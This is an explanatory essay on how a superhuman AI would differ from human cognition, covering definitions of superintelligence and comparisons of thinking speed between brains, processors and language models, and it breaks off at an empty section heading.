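# How a superhuman general intelligence would differ from human cognition: speed, integration of information, fatigue, emotion and bias

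## What superintelligence means and why machines are expected to exceed human limits

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly every domain of interest, from mathematics to social skill. Writers have discussed the idea since the 1960s, mostly imagining a computer program. They usually expect that it would think faster than people do, hold more in mind at once and work without tiring. They also expect its judgment to be free of interference from emotion and from cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from a standard of correct reasoning.

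Each of these expectations is a claim about a different human limit. The limits on how fast people think have different causes from fatigue, and a machine might share the causes of fatigue without sharing those that limit speed. It therefore matters what causes each limit and whether that cause is specific to brains.

### From Good's machine to Bostrom's three forms

The statistician I. J. Good wrote the oldest definition of superintelligence still in use. In a 1965 article, quoted by the philosopher David Chalmers in *The Singularity*, Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could in turn design a better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Speed is not part of the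 definition. Good expected a computer's pulses to be perhaps a million times faster than the brain's, but he thought the machine would probably also have to be "ultraparallel", with a great many operations going on at once (quoted in *All quotes from Irving John Good*, organism.earth).

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the comparison with people more explicit. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at nearly everything, from dealing with other people to making wise decisions and doing original science. The definition leaves open what the intellect is made of and whether it is conscious, but it excludes companies and the scientific community. Bostrom argued that these are not intellects and that a single brain outdoes them at many things. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation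 with the scientific community. This example implicitly makes speed a small part of the definition, because the scientific community is excluded partly for responding too slowly.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) keeps the demand for breadth, which rules out a chess program however strong, and distinguishes three forms.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. The simplest example is a mind upload running on fast hardware. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) describes an upload as a hypothetical mind that was once human and now runs as software. Engineers would make one by scanning a brain in fine detail and simulating its parts. If the hardware had twice the serial speed of a brain, it would finish steps that depend on one another in half the time, and the upload might experience two seconds for each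 of ours.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system" across many very general domains, according to the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*. An example could be a billion copies of one program that pool their records every hour, so that each copy knows whatever any of them has learned. Firms and universities also combine many minds, but their performance falls far short of this level.

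A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks better than people do, as people think better than other animals. Sotala cites an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. People see at a glance that a blue object is still blue under yellow light, because the brain has machinery for vision. A mind with comparable machinery for computer code might see at a glance that two programs written quite differently compute the same thing, while a human programmer has to work it out. It is disputed whether a quality superintelligence differs in kind from a very fast human mind.

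The three forms suit different tasks, so they differ in what *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, calls "direct reach". They may share the same "indirect reach", because each might eventually build the others.

### A formula for intelligence, and why speed drops out of it

Bostrom's definitions lean on the word "smarter", which someone could fairly ask him to define. The best-known mathematical attempt comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, went through the definitions that psychologists and AI researchers had offered, about 70 of them by the count in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), and boiled them down to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Then they turned the sentence into a sum:

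$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The symbols stand for the following.

- $\pi$ is the agent. Formally it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that gives the probabilities of the agent's next observation and next reward. A small example is a game in which the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right.
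- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and that never pay out more than 1 in total reward.
- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, a number between 0 and 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that computes it.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the agent's universal intelligence, is the weighted total.

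The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives simple environments more weight. An environment that takes a 10-bit program to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, a sensible person answers 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. The weighting gives higher scores to agents that bet on the simple rule.

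An agent's thinking speed doesn't affect $V$, because rewards arrive in numbered turns and the environment waits while the agent chooses. An agent that takes a century over each move scores exactly as high as one that makes the same moves in a millisecond. Learning in fewer turns can raise the total when turns are scarce. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 a turn with one that explores for 80 turns at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 every time. After 100 turns the first has about 90 and the second 36, but after 1,000 turns the first has about 900 and the second 936. Legg and Hutter considered adding limits on computing resources to the definition and rejected the idea as superfluous or wrong. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) mentions a variant built on the "Speed Prior", which gives more weight to environments that are quick to compute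 but still doesn't limit the agent's thinking time.

A speed superintelligence, by definition, makes the same choices a human mind would make, only sooner. It is the same $\pi$, so, oddly, it has the same $\Upsilon$ as the slower human. Calling it superintelligent requires a different notion of intelligence from the one in the formula, one that includes how much a mind gets done in a day. That notion is reasonable, because the world keeps changing while a mind thinks.

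The measure captures memory and reliability somewhat better, because they affect results. An agent that ignores what happened ten turns ago, or acts erratically, will usually collect less reward. The highest-scoring agent, which Hutter named AIXI, is a mathematical ideal, and nobody can compute the measure directly for a real system.

### What recent definitions count

Most current work tries to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human breadth, and treats superintelligence as anything beyond that. The systems being tested are language models, which are neural networks trained first to predict text and then to answer, reason and act. Training sets a model's weights, the many numbers that determine how it behaves. The model reads and writes in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Its context window is the number of tokens it can take into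 account at once.

In 2023, a team at Google DeepMind proposed a scheme for grading AI systems called "Levels of AGI". *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) explains that the scheme separates depth, meaning how well a system does a task, from breadth, meaning how many kinds of task it can do. Systems are graded against skilled adults, and one that outperforms all of them across a wide range of tasks is labeled "artificial superintelligence". The grades are based only on performance, so a system can reach the top grade regardless of its method or speed.

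Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, took the opposite route and looked inside. Their yardstick is a well-educated adult: an AGI has to be at least as versatile in its thinking as such a person, and at least as good at it. They borrow their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model behind most modern IQ tests. Ten abilities carry 10 points each. Four of them bear on the differences at issue here:

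| Ability | What the tests ask for | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | quick reading, writing, arithmetic, visual search, reactions | 3 | 3 |
| Working memory | holding and changing items in text, sound and images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | keeping new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | fluent recall without invented facts | 4 | 4 |
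| All ten abilities (out of 100) | | 27 | 57 |

In the speed row, both models scored low even though language models write quickly. They earned full marks for reading, writing and arithmetic but nothing on the other seven tests, several of which need sight, hearing or a mouse pointer. The scale also stops at the level of a well-educated adult, so a model that reads a novel in a minute earns the same single point for reading as one that only keeps pace with a person. In the retrieval row, both models lost all four points for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The scores date from 2025 and both models have since had successors, so they are a poor guide to today's best systems.

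Combining such a profile into a single score requires judgement. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the theory of human abilities is independent of the AI debate, but the adaptation of the tests and the weighting are not, and recommends that researchers disclose those choices. With equal weights, a strong ability can make up for a missing one. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), however, starts from the observation that an extreme deficit in one area usually impairs the whole person, and recalculates the scores under different rules of aggregation. With a geometric mean, for instance, a single zero makes the total zero, and GPT-5 has a zero for storing new memories. The point also applies to superintelligence, since a system a thousand times faster than any person might still be unable to run a company if it could not remember the previous week.

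Public statements give less detail. The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. It describes superintelligence as AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by a system's ability to outperform people at economically valuable work. Neither description covers speed, memory or reliability. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives a more specific account of "powerful AI" that includes a speed and a number of copies.

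Of these framings, only that of Hendrycks and colleagues covers speed, memory and reliability, and it defines human-level AI. Under nearly all the others, a slow system could count as superintelligent if its results were good enough. The claim that a superintelligence would be fast, tireless and unbiased is therefore a prediction, and it needs support beyond the meaning of the word.

### Two lists of machine advantages

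Much of that support goes back to two lists from the early 2010s, before anyone had a general-purpose language model to examine.

Kaj Sotala's survey is more systematic, with four headings for the advantages that a "digital mind" (an upload or an AGI) might have over a person.

*Hardware* covers speed, parallel processing and memory. Even small differences in speed add up, since a mind that runs 10% faster gains more than a month of thinking time every year. Parallel hardware could let a mind follow more trains of thought at once and weigh more considerations in one decision, though it may not make the mind faster, because some steps have to wait for others.

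*Self-improvement* covers what a mind could do with access to its own code. It could adopt better algorithms, which can improve performance more than better hardware does. Sotala cites a production-planning benchmark on which performance improved 43-million-fold between 1988 and 2003, a factor of about 1,000 from hardware and 43,000 from algorithms. It could also design new mental modules, like the one for reading code, and alter its own motivation to limit fatigue and boredom. An operator could save an upload in a rested state and return to that copy whenever the running one began to tire, while an AGI "might not need to have boredom built into it in the first place".

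*Co-operation* covers copying, shared goals, better communication and the transfer of skills. Raising and training a human worker takes two or three decades, but a digital mind can be duplicated in the time it takes to copy its file, provided there is hardware to run the copy.

Sotala calls biases *human handicaps* and traces them to three sources. Some are shortcuts that save effort, or assumptions that no longer suit the modern world. Some come from treating every other mind as if it were human. The rest are social, because people may have evolved to hold beliefs that win allies, true or not. He notes that people with higher general intelligence are less prone to overconfidence and hindsight bias, which he takes as evidence that limited computing power causes at least some bias.

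Bostrom's 2014 book lists ten advantages of digital minds over biological ones, and AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the list in full. Five concern hardware: the speed of the basic elements (about 200 cycles a second for a neuron and about two billion for a processor), the speed of signals between them, their number, storage capacity, and a combined entry for reliability, lifespan and sensors. The other five concern software: digital minds are easier to edit, they are easier to copy, copies with a common goal avoid the conflicts of human groups, they can exchange memories as data files, and designers can give them new modules and algorithms. In an earlier short essay called *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) suggested that better architectures and learning algorithms, though harder to predict, may matter more than processing power and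 memory.

Sotala's and Bostrom's lists both include speed, memory and copying. Sotala devotes a section to bias and mentions emotion only in passing, while Bostrom's list includes neither. The popular picture of a calm, impartial machine therefore has much less support than the picture of a fast one.

Bostrom and Sotala both add cautions that later retellings tend to omit. Bostrom warns that it would be misleading to compare human working memory directly with a computer's RAM. Sotala concedes that nearly all the advantages he describes depend on minds being easy to understand and modify, and calls it an open question how far anyone could realise them. His caution applies to language models, because nobody writes their behaviour line by line and neither people nor the models themselves can simply read and correct the weights.

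In a post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the legal philosopher John Danaher assessed the first three headings of Sotala's survey, leaving out the biases. He found the case "reasonably powerful", but not enough to support the conclusions people usually want to draw from it. A machine's advantages would have to be of the right kind as well as large to support an intelligence explosion or a catastrophe, and Danaher thought the link was still sketchy. He also doubted some of the listed advantages. Perfect co-operation, for example, depends on which algorithms the machines adopt, and some self-interest might be useful to any very intelligent machine.

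### The argument from absent causes

Many entries on both lists share one pattern of reasoning, the argument from absent causes:

1. People have a certain limit.
2. Some feature of human biology causes that limit.
3. A machine would lack that feature.
4. Therefore a machine would lack the limit.

Bostrom writes that brains tire after a few hours of work and decay after some decades, and that "microprocessors are not subject to these limitations". These premises are true, but it doesn't follow that a machine intelligence would be free of the same limits. The argument also needs the premise that nothing else in the machine would produce them, and in most of the interesting cases the whole difficulty is in establishing that premise.

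Bostrom's sentence compares brains with processors, but the comparison that matters is between two minds. Sotala's uploads show why. A faithful upload of a brain would tire even though its chips do not, because it copies the processes that make a brain tire. Its operator would therefore need the rested copy.

For some limits, it is easy to accept the missing premise that nothing else would impose the same limit on a machine. A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on what a body can supply. A data centre has neither constraint, and it is hard to think of anything else that would keep a machine as small as a head. For other limits, the argument can fail in three ways.

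The limit may have a second cause that machines share. If the mental shortcuts behind some biases are left over from evolution, a machine could do without them. But Sotala also describes them as the best a mind can do with its computing resources, and every machine has finite resources too. More computing power moves the point at which shortcuts become necessary but doesn't remove it.

Training may reproduce human limits in a machine. A language model acquires its habits from text that people wrote and from further training on people's judgements, so it can pick up a human error without having the biology that first produced it. Sotala, writing about boredom, assumes instead that a designer decides what to build in.

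A machine may lose track of a long project for a different reason than a person does. People tire and forget. GPT-5 does not tire, but it scored zero for storing new information, so its users put everything relevant into the context window. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "contortion". It takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fails for work that needs days or weeks of accumulated context. Someone who saw only the finished project might not be able to tell whether a person or a machine had lost track of it.

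Language models are the obvious place to check such claims, since they are the most general artificial systems that exist. If a language model does something better than people, then machines can exceed humans at that task. A human-like weakness in a language model shows that a system can have the weakness without having a brain. It does not show that every machine must have it, because the cause may lie in how engineers build and train language models. Bostrom's definition does not specify how a superintelligence is built, and one might share very little of today's design. Hendrycks and colleagues already sketch one possible change, a module that keeps adjusting the weights as the system gains experience, which would target the missing long-term memory.

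The scores also suggest which weaknesses are likely to last. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the score for on-the-spot reasoning rose from 0 to 7 and the score for hearing from 0 to 6, while those for speed, memory storage and retrieval did not change. Two models from one company are a small sample, but nobody could have predicted from GPT-4's scores alone that reasoning would improve and memory would not.

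## How fast humans and machines think

Speed comes first on both Bostrom's and Sotala's lists of machine advantages. People use the word for four different quantities, and a machine can lead humans by a factor of ten million on one of them and by very little on another.

The switching rate of a component is how often a neuron can fire or a processor's clock can tick. Signal travel time is how long a message takes to get from one part of the system to another. Serial speed is how fast the system completes steps that each depend on the one before. The time to finish a task is how long someone waits for the answer. Faster components usually help with all of these, but the finished task can speed up much less than the components do.

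### Neurons, processors and the size of a brain

Bostrom's figures, reprinted by AI Impacts, put a processor's speed at two billion cycles a second, ten million times a neuron's peak firing rate of about 200 times a second. The endnotes to his *Superintelligence* add that most neurons fire more slowly than this, though a rare type may reach 750 times a second. Even compared with that rare type, the processor's rate is about 2.7 million times higher.

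Slow firing limits how many steps a brain can take in a row. At 200 firings a second, each step takes 5 milliseconds, so a chain of neurons can complete at most 200 steps in a second. Bostrom sets the practical limit lower. By his estimate, a mental task that takes less than a second involves at most about a hundred steps in a row, and possibly just a few dozen. People recognise a face in less than a second, so the brain must rely on huge numbers of neurons working in parallel rather than on a long calculation. This approach works very well for recognition but very badly for long division, because each digit depends on the previous one. Bostrom points out that many of the most useful algorithms in computing are also sequential.

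Signals also travel slowly in a brain. The fibres that connect neurons carry them at 120 metres a second or less, while light covers 300 million metres in the same time. Bostrom converts this into a limit on size. Suppose that any two parts of a mind have to be able to exchange a message and a reply within 10 milliseconds. A one-way trip may then take 5 milliseconds at most, and if the mind is a sphere, its diameter $d$ and volume $V$ follow from the signal speed $v$:

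$$d = v \times 0.005\ \text{s}, \qquad V = \frac{\pi}{6}\,d^{3}$$

If signals travel at 120 metres a second, the sphere can be 60 centimetres across, with a volume of 0.11 cubic metres. For an electronic system, Bostrom gives about 6 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres, the size of a dwarf planet. He mentions the full speed of light just before this figure, but he assumes signals at 70% of that speed, according to the endnotes. The full speed would give 1.8 × 10¹⁸ cubic metres. His assumption is fair, since light in an optical fibre travels at about 68% of its speed in empty space.

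A human brain fills about 1.3 litres, roughly a ninetieth of the limit that signal travel time sets for a biological brain. Travel time therefore doesn't explain why human brains are small, and the calculation matters mainly for much larger minds. Thin nerve fibres, though, carry signals much more slowly than 120 metres a second, and the endnotes give delays of up to 100 milliseconds within the nervous system. Signals cross a computer chip in less than a nanosecond.

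According to the endnotes, a mind at least a million times faster than a human one is physically possible. Light travels more than a million times faster than nerve signals, and transistors are already more than a million times faster than neurons. A firing synapse (the junction between two neurons) also gives off over a million times more heat than thermodynamics requires. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, similarly claims that physics permits geniuses who think tens of thousands of times faster than people, if not millions or billions. The most extreme figure in the endnotes comes from the physicist Seth Lloyd's "ultimate laptop", which would run a simulated brain about 10²⁹ times faster than the original. Bostrom cites it to illustrate the limits set by basic physics, not as something anyone could build.

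All of these numbers are upper limits on how fast a mind could think, given the speed of its parts. Actual thought could be slower, and in humans it is surprisingly far below the limit.

### Ten bits a second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) measured human speed by how much information a person's behaviour carries, which they estimated at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

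Typing is their main example. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, which is two words or ten characters a second. A character could in principle be any key on the keyboard, but English is so predictable that each one carries only about 1 bit of news:

$$2\ \frac{\text{words}}{\text{s}} \times 5\ \frac{\text{characters}}{\text{word}} \times 1\ \frac{\text{bit}}{\text{character}} = 10\ \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{s}}$$

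In The Transmitter's interview *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'*, Meister gives a more intuitive version. In the next second, the typist could produce any of roughly 1,000 strings of letters, and ten yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one. How hard the typist strikes a key doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text.

People process information slowly even in tasks that need little movement, so finger speed doesn't explain the limit. Before solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded, a record holder looked at it for 5.5 seconds, hardly moving. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so he took in 65 bits, or 11.8 bits a second. The champion at memorising a shuffled deck of cards managed about 18 bits a second, and the champion at memorising strings of ones and zeros managed about 5.

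Some entries in Zheng and Meister's table are several times higher: 39 bits per second for speech, 28 to 45 for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising an object. Part of the spread comes from differences in method. Zheng and Meister note that the speech figure comes from a comparison of 17 languages that left in much of the redundancy. When they apply their method for typing to English narration at 160 words a minute, they get 13 bits per second. The overall estimate is best read as somewhere between 5 and 50 bits per second, which is still tiny compared with the information that enters the senses.

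The human senses take in an estimated 10⁹ bits per second. A single cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and one eye has six million of them, for a total of 1.6 billion. Sensory input is therefore about 100 million times the information rate of behaviour. This ratio depends on where the input is measured, because the retina compresses the signal and the optic nerve carries only 100 million bits per second or less. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports another estimate for the retina's output, of about 10 million bits per second. Even at that rate, a person acts on only about one bit in a million.

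The best-known objection is that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate". Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants and so has a commercial interest in high numbers, roughly calculates that posture alone requires about 465 bits per second, if 14 groups of joints can each take ten positions and the body updates them ten times a second. That figure is too high, because joints don't move independently and people don't use all positions equally often, but Zheng and Meister's method doesn't count posture at all.

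Zheng and Meister do reply to a different objection about unconscious processing, which concerns learning. Kittens raised among vertical stripes develop altered visual wiring, but they calculate that the kittens have absorbed only about 2 bits about the directions of lines in their world. This may be right, but it has no bearing on how much information it takes to stay upright. Sauerbrei accepts the estimate for conscious tasks and memories, where he called the argument "pretty airtight". *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) makes the same distinction, interpreting the 10 bits as a measure of how fast a person can form and choose between options that change the outcome of a task, while the body and the lower levels of the nervous system handle much of the rest.

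The rate may not be constant. In experiments from the 1950s, people pressed a key to match whichever of several lamps lit up. Adding lamps slowed them down just enough to keep the rate at about 5 bits per second. But *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* (Lam and Zénon, 2021) studied a continuous task, in which people's movements had to follow something they saw. It counted only the information people used to correct for surprises, and found that this rate rose as the task got harder. Ten bits per second therefore looks more like a typical value than a fixed limit.

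Zheng and Meister could not establish why human behaviour is so slow, which may be their most important result for a comparison with machines. A single neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person, so slow neurons alone don't explain it. Neither noise nor a shortage of neurons seems to explain it either, because individual neurons are quite precise and a simulated circuit of 2,000 can reproduce many features of simple decisions. Zheng and Meister suspect that behaviour is slow largely because the brain handles deliberate tasks one at a time, but nobody has explained in terms of neurons why it does so.

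This is a problem for the argument from absent causes, because we can't say that a machine would lack the cause of a limit until we know what that cause is. It matters less for an upload, since running a simulated brain at twice the speed would also double the speed of the bottleneck, whatever it is. A machine with a different design might have no such bottleneck, or it might have a different one.

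### Why a gigahertz chip writes fifty tokens a second

Language models also have a bottleneck, which engineers understand well. The AI researcher Ege Erdil described it in 2024 in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, because he kept meeting people who compared neurons with processors and concluded that AI thinks many orders of magnitude faster than humans.

Most language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), whose clocks tick about a billion times a second, but any useful operation takes more than one tick. On the A100, a GPU made by Nvidia, fetching a number takes about 30 ticks from the nearest memory and 200 to 350 from the next nearest. A language model's work consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which combine large grids of numbers. Even the smallest takes the A100 about 4.5 microseconds, and those large enough to use the chip efficiently take at least 100 microseconds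 each.

They also have to happen in order. Erdil considers a typical large model with about 100 layers and at least two multiplications per layer that can't overlap. Each layer works on the output of the layer before it, so the delays add up:

$$200 \times 100\ \mu\text{s} = 20\ \text{ms per token}, \qquad \frac{1}{20\ \text{ms}} = 50\ \text{tokens per second}$$

The model can't start on the next token until it has finished the current one, because the finished token is part of the input for the next. During the same 20 milliseconds the chip can work on requests from many other users. That raises its throughput, but no single user gets an answer any sooner.

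In those 20 milliseconds the chip's clock ticks about 28 million times, while a neuron at its peak rate fires four times. Nearly all of the chip's millionfold lead in switching rate is gone by the time a single token appears, but some remains. The model completes 200 sequential steps in that time, or 10,000 a second, compared with Bostrom's limit of roughly 100 a second for the brain. This makes the machine's serial speed about 100 times the brain's if a matrix multiplication counts as one step, which is a loose comparison.

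Erdil goes further and concludes that there is "no meaningful sense" in which today's models think faster than people. One of his reasons is that the brain does the equivalent of roughly 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, about as many as a top GPU of the time. A model needs only 10¹¹ to 10¹² operations per token, so that much computing power could run it at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. But nobody can write or speak nearly that fast, and somebody waiting for an answer cares about output speed.

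Erdil also describes 50 tokens a second as "not too far from human reading speed". At three quarters of a word per token, that is 2,250 words a minute. Adults read non-fiction at about 238, according to a figure that Xie and Alanwar cite, so the model is more than nine times faster. Erdil is right that clock rates are no guide to the speed of thought, but the machine is still faster by his own numbers.

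### How much faster models could run

The 20 milliseconds are partly an economic choice. If each multiplication took the minimum 4.5 microseconds, 200 of them would take less than a millisecond, and the model could write about 1,100 tokens a second. To reach that speed, an operator would have to divide each layer among many chips, most of which would be idle most of the time, and communication between the chips would reduce the gain. Commercial services have little reason to do this when the same chips could serve more customers.

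A different reply to Erdil compares power instead of clock rates. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and by a rough estimate, silicon packs 10,000 times as much power into the same space. On this view, the brain is slow because evolution had to save energy, and a very large, slow memory was the most energy-efficient way to get a lot of intelligence. Chip makers don't have to save energy in this way and have been pushing against the physical limits on size and heat for years. Once a program can think as well as a brain at any speed, the hardware should be able to run it much faster. The reasoning is sound, but the conclusion depends heavily on first having such a program, and a high power density doesn't make today's algorithms as efficient as the brain's.

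In a comment on Erdil's post, an engineer who works on chips for running AI models proposed a much more radical design, in which every connection in the network has its own circuit. The engineer estimated that a model with 175 billion weights would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time, and could run one to two million times faster than a brain. Erdil replied that with 10¹⁵ such circuits, the chip would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes over three microseconds to travel one kilometre, so a single clock for the whole chip could tick at most 300,000 times a second, only a few hundred times faster than the engineer's estimate of the brain's rate. The engineer answered that the design would be split across thousands of small chips rather than built as one, with each chip handling part of a layer and passing its results on by optical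 link. Erdil doubted that this would reduce the delay per token.

They did not take the technical question further, but the engineer suggested that such a machine might never be built, because slower systems that share their hardware earn far more from the same silicon and electricity. The engineer also thought that extra speed would not help the models of the time, which already tended to go badly wrong within a few minutes.

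Some specialised chips are already much faster than Erdil's figure. In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen cites a 2025 test in which hardware from the chip company Cerebras ran a 70-billion-weight version of Llama, Meta's open model, at 1,500 tokens a second. It finished its task in about 1.5 seconds, a twentyfold improvement. Gwern argues that this is still far from the limit and lists ten ways to cut the delay further.

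Several ways to speed up a model reduce the number of tokens and require no change to the chip. Programmers could design a language for models to write in, with a vocabulary so large that a whole program takes a handful of tokens. Developers could train models to reason more tersely, or to reason in their internal activations without writing the steps down. They could also shrink the model by storing its weights less precisely, deleting those that matter least or merging several layers into one. A model could also start several short lines of reasoning at once and keep the best, or prepare replies to a user's likely answers before the user gives one.

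The rest of the list concerns hardware. Operators could run chips at higher clock rates with more aggressive cooling, or replace electronic components with optical ones. They could also build a chip for a single model, with the trained weights fixed in its circuits. Such a chip would not have to fetch the weights from memory for each token, which takes up much of an ordinary chip's time, but it would be of little use once a better model came out. Developers could also retrain the model to fit the chip, until the model no longer had distinct layers and became one dense, irregular network of logic gates.

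Gwern "wouldn't be surprised" if these methods together cut the time for the task from 1,500 milliseconds to about 10. That figure is a guess, and the combined gain may be smaller than the product of the separate gains, since several of the methods remove the same waste. Some would also make the model worse. Still, much of the list is ordinary engineering.

### Words per minute

Most published output speeds for current models are above Erdil's 50 tokens a second. LMSpeed, a website that compares models, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 85.8 tokens a second and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 44.9. Both models date from 2026 and already have successors. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, in the version released in August 2026, writes about 78 tokens a second. Multiplying tokens per second by 45 gives words per minute, which can be compared with human speeds.

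| Activity or model | Words per minute | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Typing, average volunteer | 51 | The New York Times |
| Typing, advanced | 120 | Zheng and Meister |
| Narration at a comfortable pace | 160 | Zheng and Meister |
| Reading non-fiction | 238 | Xie and Alanwar |
| Speed-reading, with poorer comprehension | up to 700 | Zheng and Meister |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 2,000 | LMSpeed |
| GPT-5.4 | about 3,900 | LMSpeed |
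| GPT-5 (2025) | about 4,300 | LMSpeed |
| Llama 70B on Cerebras hardware (2025) | about 67,500 | Gwern |

The three models from OpenAI and Anthropic generate text 13 to 27 times as fast as a narrator speaks and 8 to 18 times as fast as an adult reads. Counting one bit per character, as Zheng and Meister do, the models produce about 170 to 360 bits per second, compared with 10 for the typist. The Cerebras system produces more than 5,000 bits per second, which fits Zheng and Meister's expectation that machines will think at kilobits per second.

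Inner speech is a poor measure of how fast people think, though it seems the natural thing to compare with a model's written reasoning. Xie and Alanwar describe research on adults who report having little inner speech. These adults do worse on rhymes and on keeping words in mind but as well as other people on other tasks, so their thinking can't run at the pace of a voice in their heads.

A model can process many of its input tokens in parallel because the whole input is there from the start, but it has to write its answer one token after another. Longer inputs still take longer to process. Epoch AI, a research institute, measured how long four 2026 models took to produce their first token without reasoning first. The delay grew roughly in proportion to the length of the input for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, while for two versions of GPT-5.6 each extra stretch of text added more delay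 than the one before.

### Why words are a poor measure of thought

The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt forecasts machine speed in words per minute. The unit is convenient, but it leaves out most of what happens when a model works on something difficult.

The usual measure of output speed leaves out the wait before a response begins. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5* defines output speed as tokens per second after the first piece of the response has arrived. The wait can be long for a model that reasons before it answers. LMSpeed gives a wait of 198 seconds for GPT-5.4 and 1.3 seconds for Claude Opus 4.6. A 500-token answer would then take about 204 seconds from GPT-5.4 and about 12 from Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 has nearly twice the output speed but takes about 16 times as long to finish. Including the wait, it delivers 110 words a minute, slightly fewer than an advanced typist.

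At GPT-5.4's measured speed, 198 seconds is long enough for about 17,000 tokens of reasoning, so it would be just as wrong to call it the slower thinker. On LMSpeed's list, it also scores higher than Opus 4.6 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with 92% against 84%. Developers and users can often trade speed for quality by letting a model reason for longer or by choosing a larger one, so a comparison of speeds means little unless the answers are similar in quality.

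Models also differ in how many turns they take to complete a task. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested several on realistic tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task, GPT-5.6 Sol took 45, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 took 60. If their turns were equally long, Astra could write at less than half the speed of Opus 5 and still finish first. But Astra's work was slightly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol's, so it may have taken fewer turns partly by sacrificing quality.

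Better engineering could speed up a model's thinking while reducing the number of words it uses. If a developer teaches a model to reason in 100 words instead of 1,000, it answers sooner, but its words per minute stay the same. Xie and Alanwar report that models which reason in their internal numbers, without words, already beat written reasoning on several tasks. These models reason at zero words per minute. Words per minute doesn't measure much of human thought either. People who have lost most of their language to brain damage can still do algebra and work out what somebody else believes.

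We can still time humans and machines on the same task, done to the same standard, but the results vary enormously from task to task. In the discussion below his post, Erdil estimated that computers multiply large numbers at least ten orders of magnitude faster than people, and that a language model produces text about 20 times faster. On some tasks, machines have been slower. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue played chess about as well as the world champion Garry Kasparov, but it needed a supercomputer. Programs on ordinary computers could match the best players only if they had orders of magnitude more time. The first machine to equal people at some kind of thinking may likewise be slower than they are.

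## What greater speed and more copies would achieve

Suppose a machine thinks as well as a capable person, but 10, 100 or 10,000 times faster. A real machine's speed advantage would vary greatly from task to task, but a fixed factor makes the consequences easy to calculate. The table below converts each factor into subjective time, meaning the time a person would need for the same amount of thinking, whether or not the machine experiences anything.

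| | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 10,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking done in one calendar day | 10 days | 100 days | 27 years |
| Thinking done in one calendar year | 10 years | 100 years | 10,000 years |
| Subjective wait for an email answered in an hour | 10 hours | 4 days | 14 months |
| Subjective wait for a two-week cell culture | 20 weeks | 4 years | 380 years |

At the highest speed, a machine could do most of a career's thinking in a day. But cells would still divide at their usual rate, so waiting for a culture to grow would be like a person waiting nearly four centuries. The machine could do other work in the meantime, but nothing that depended on the result.

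### When only part of the work speeds up

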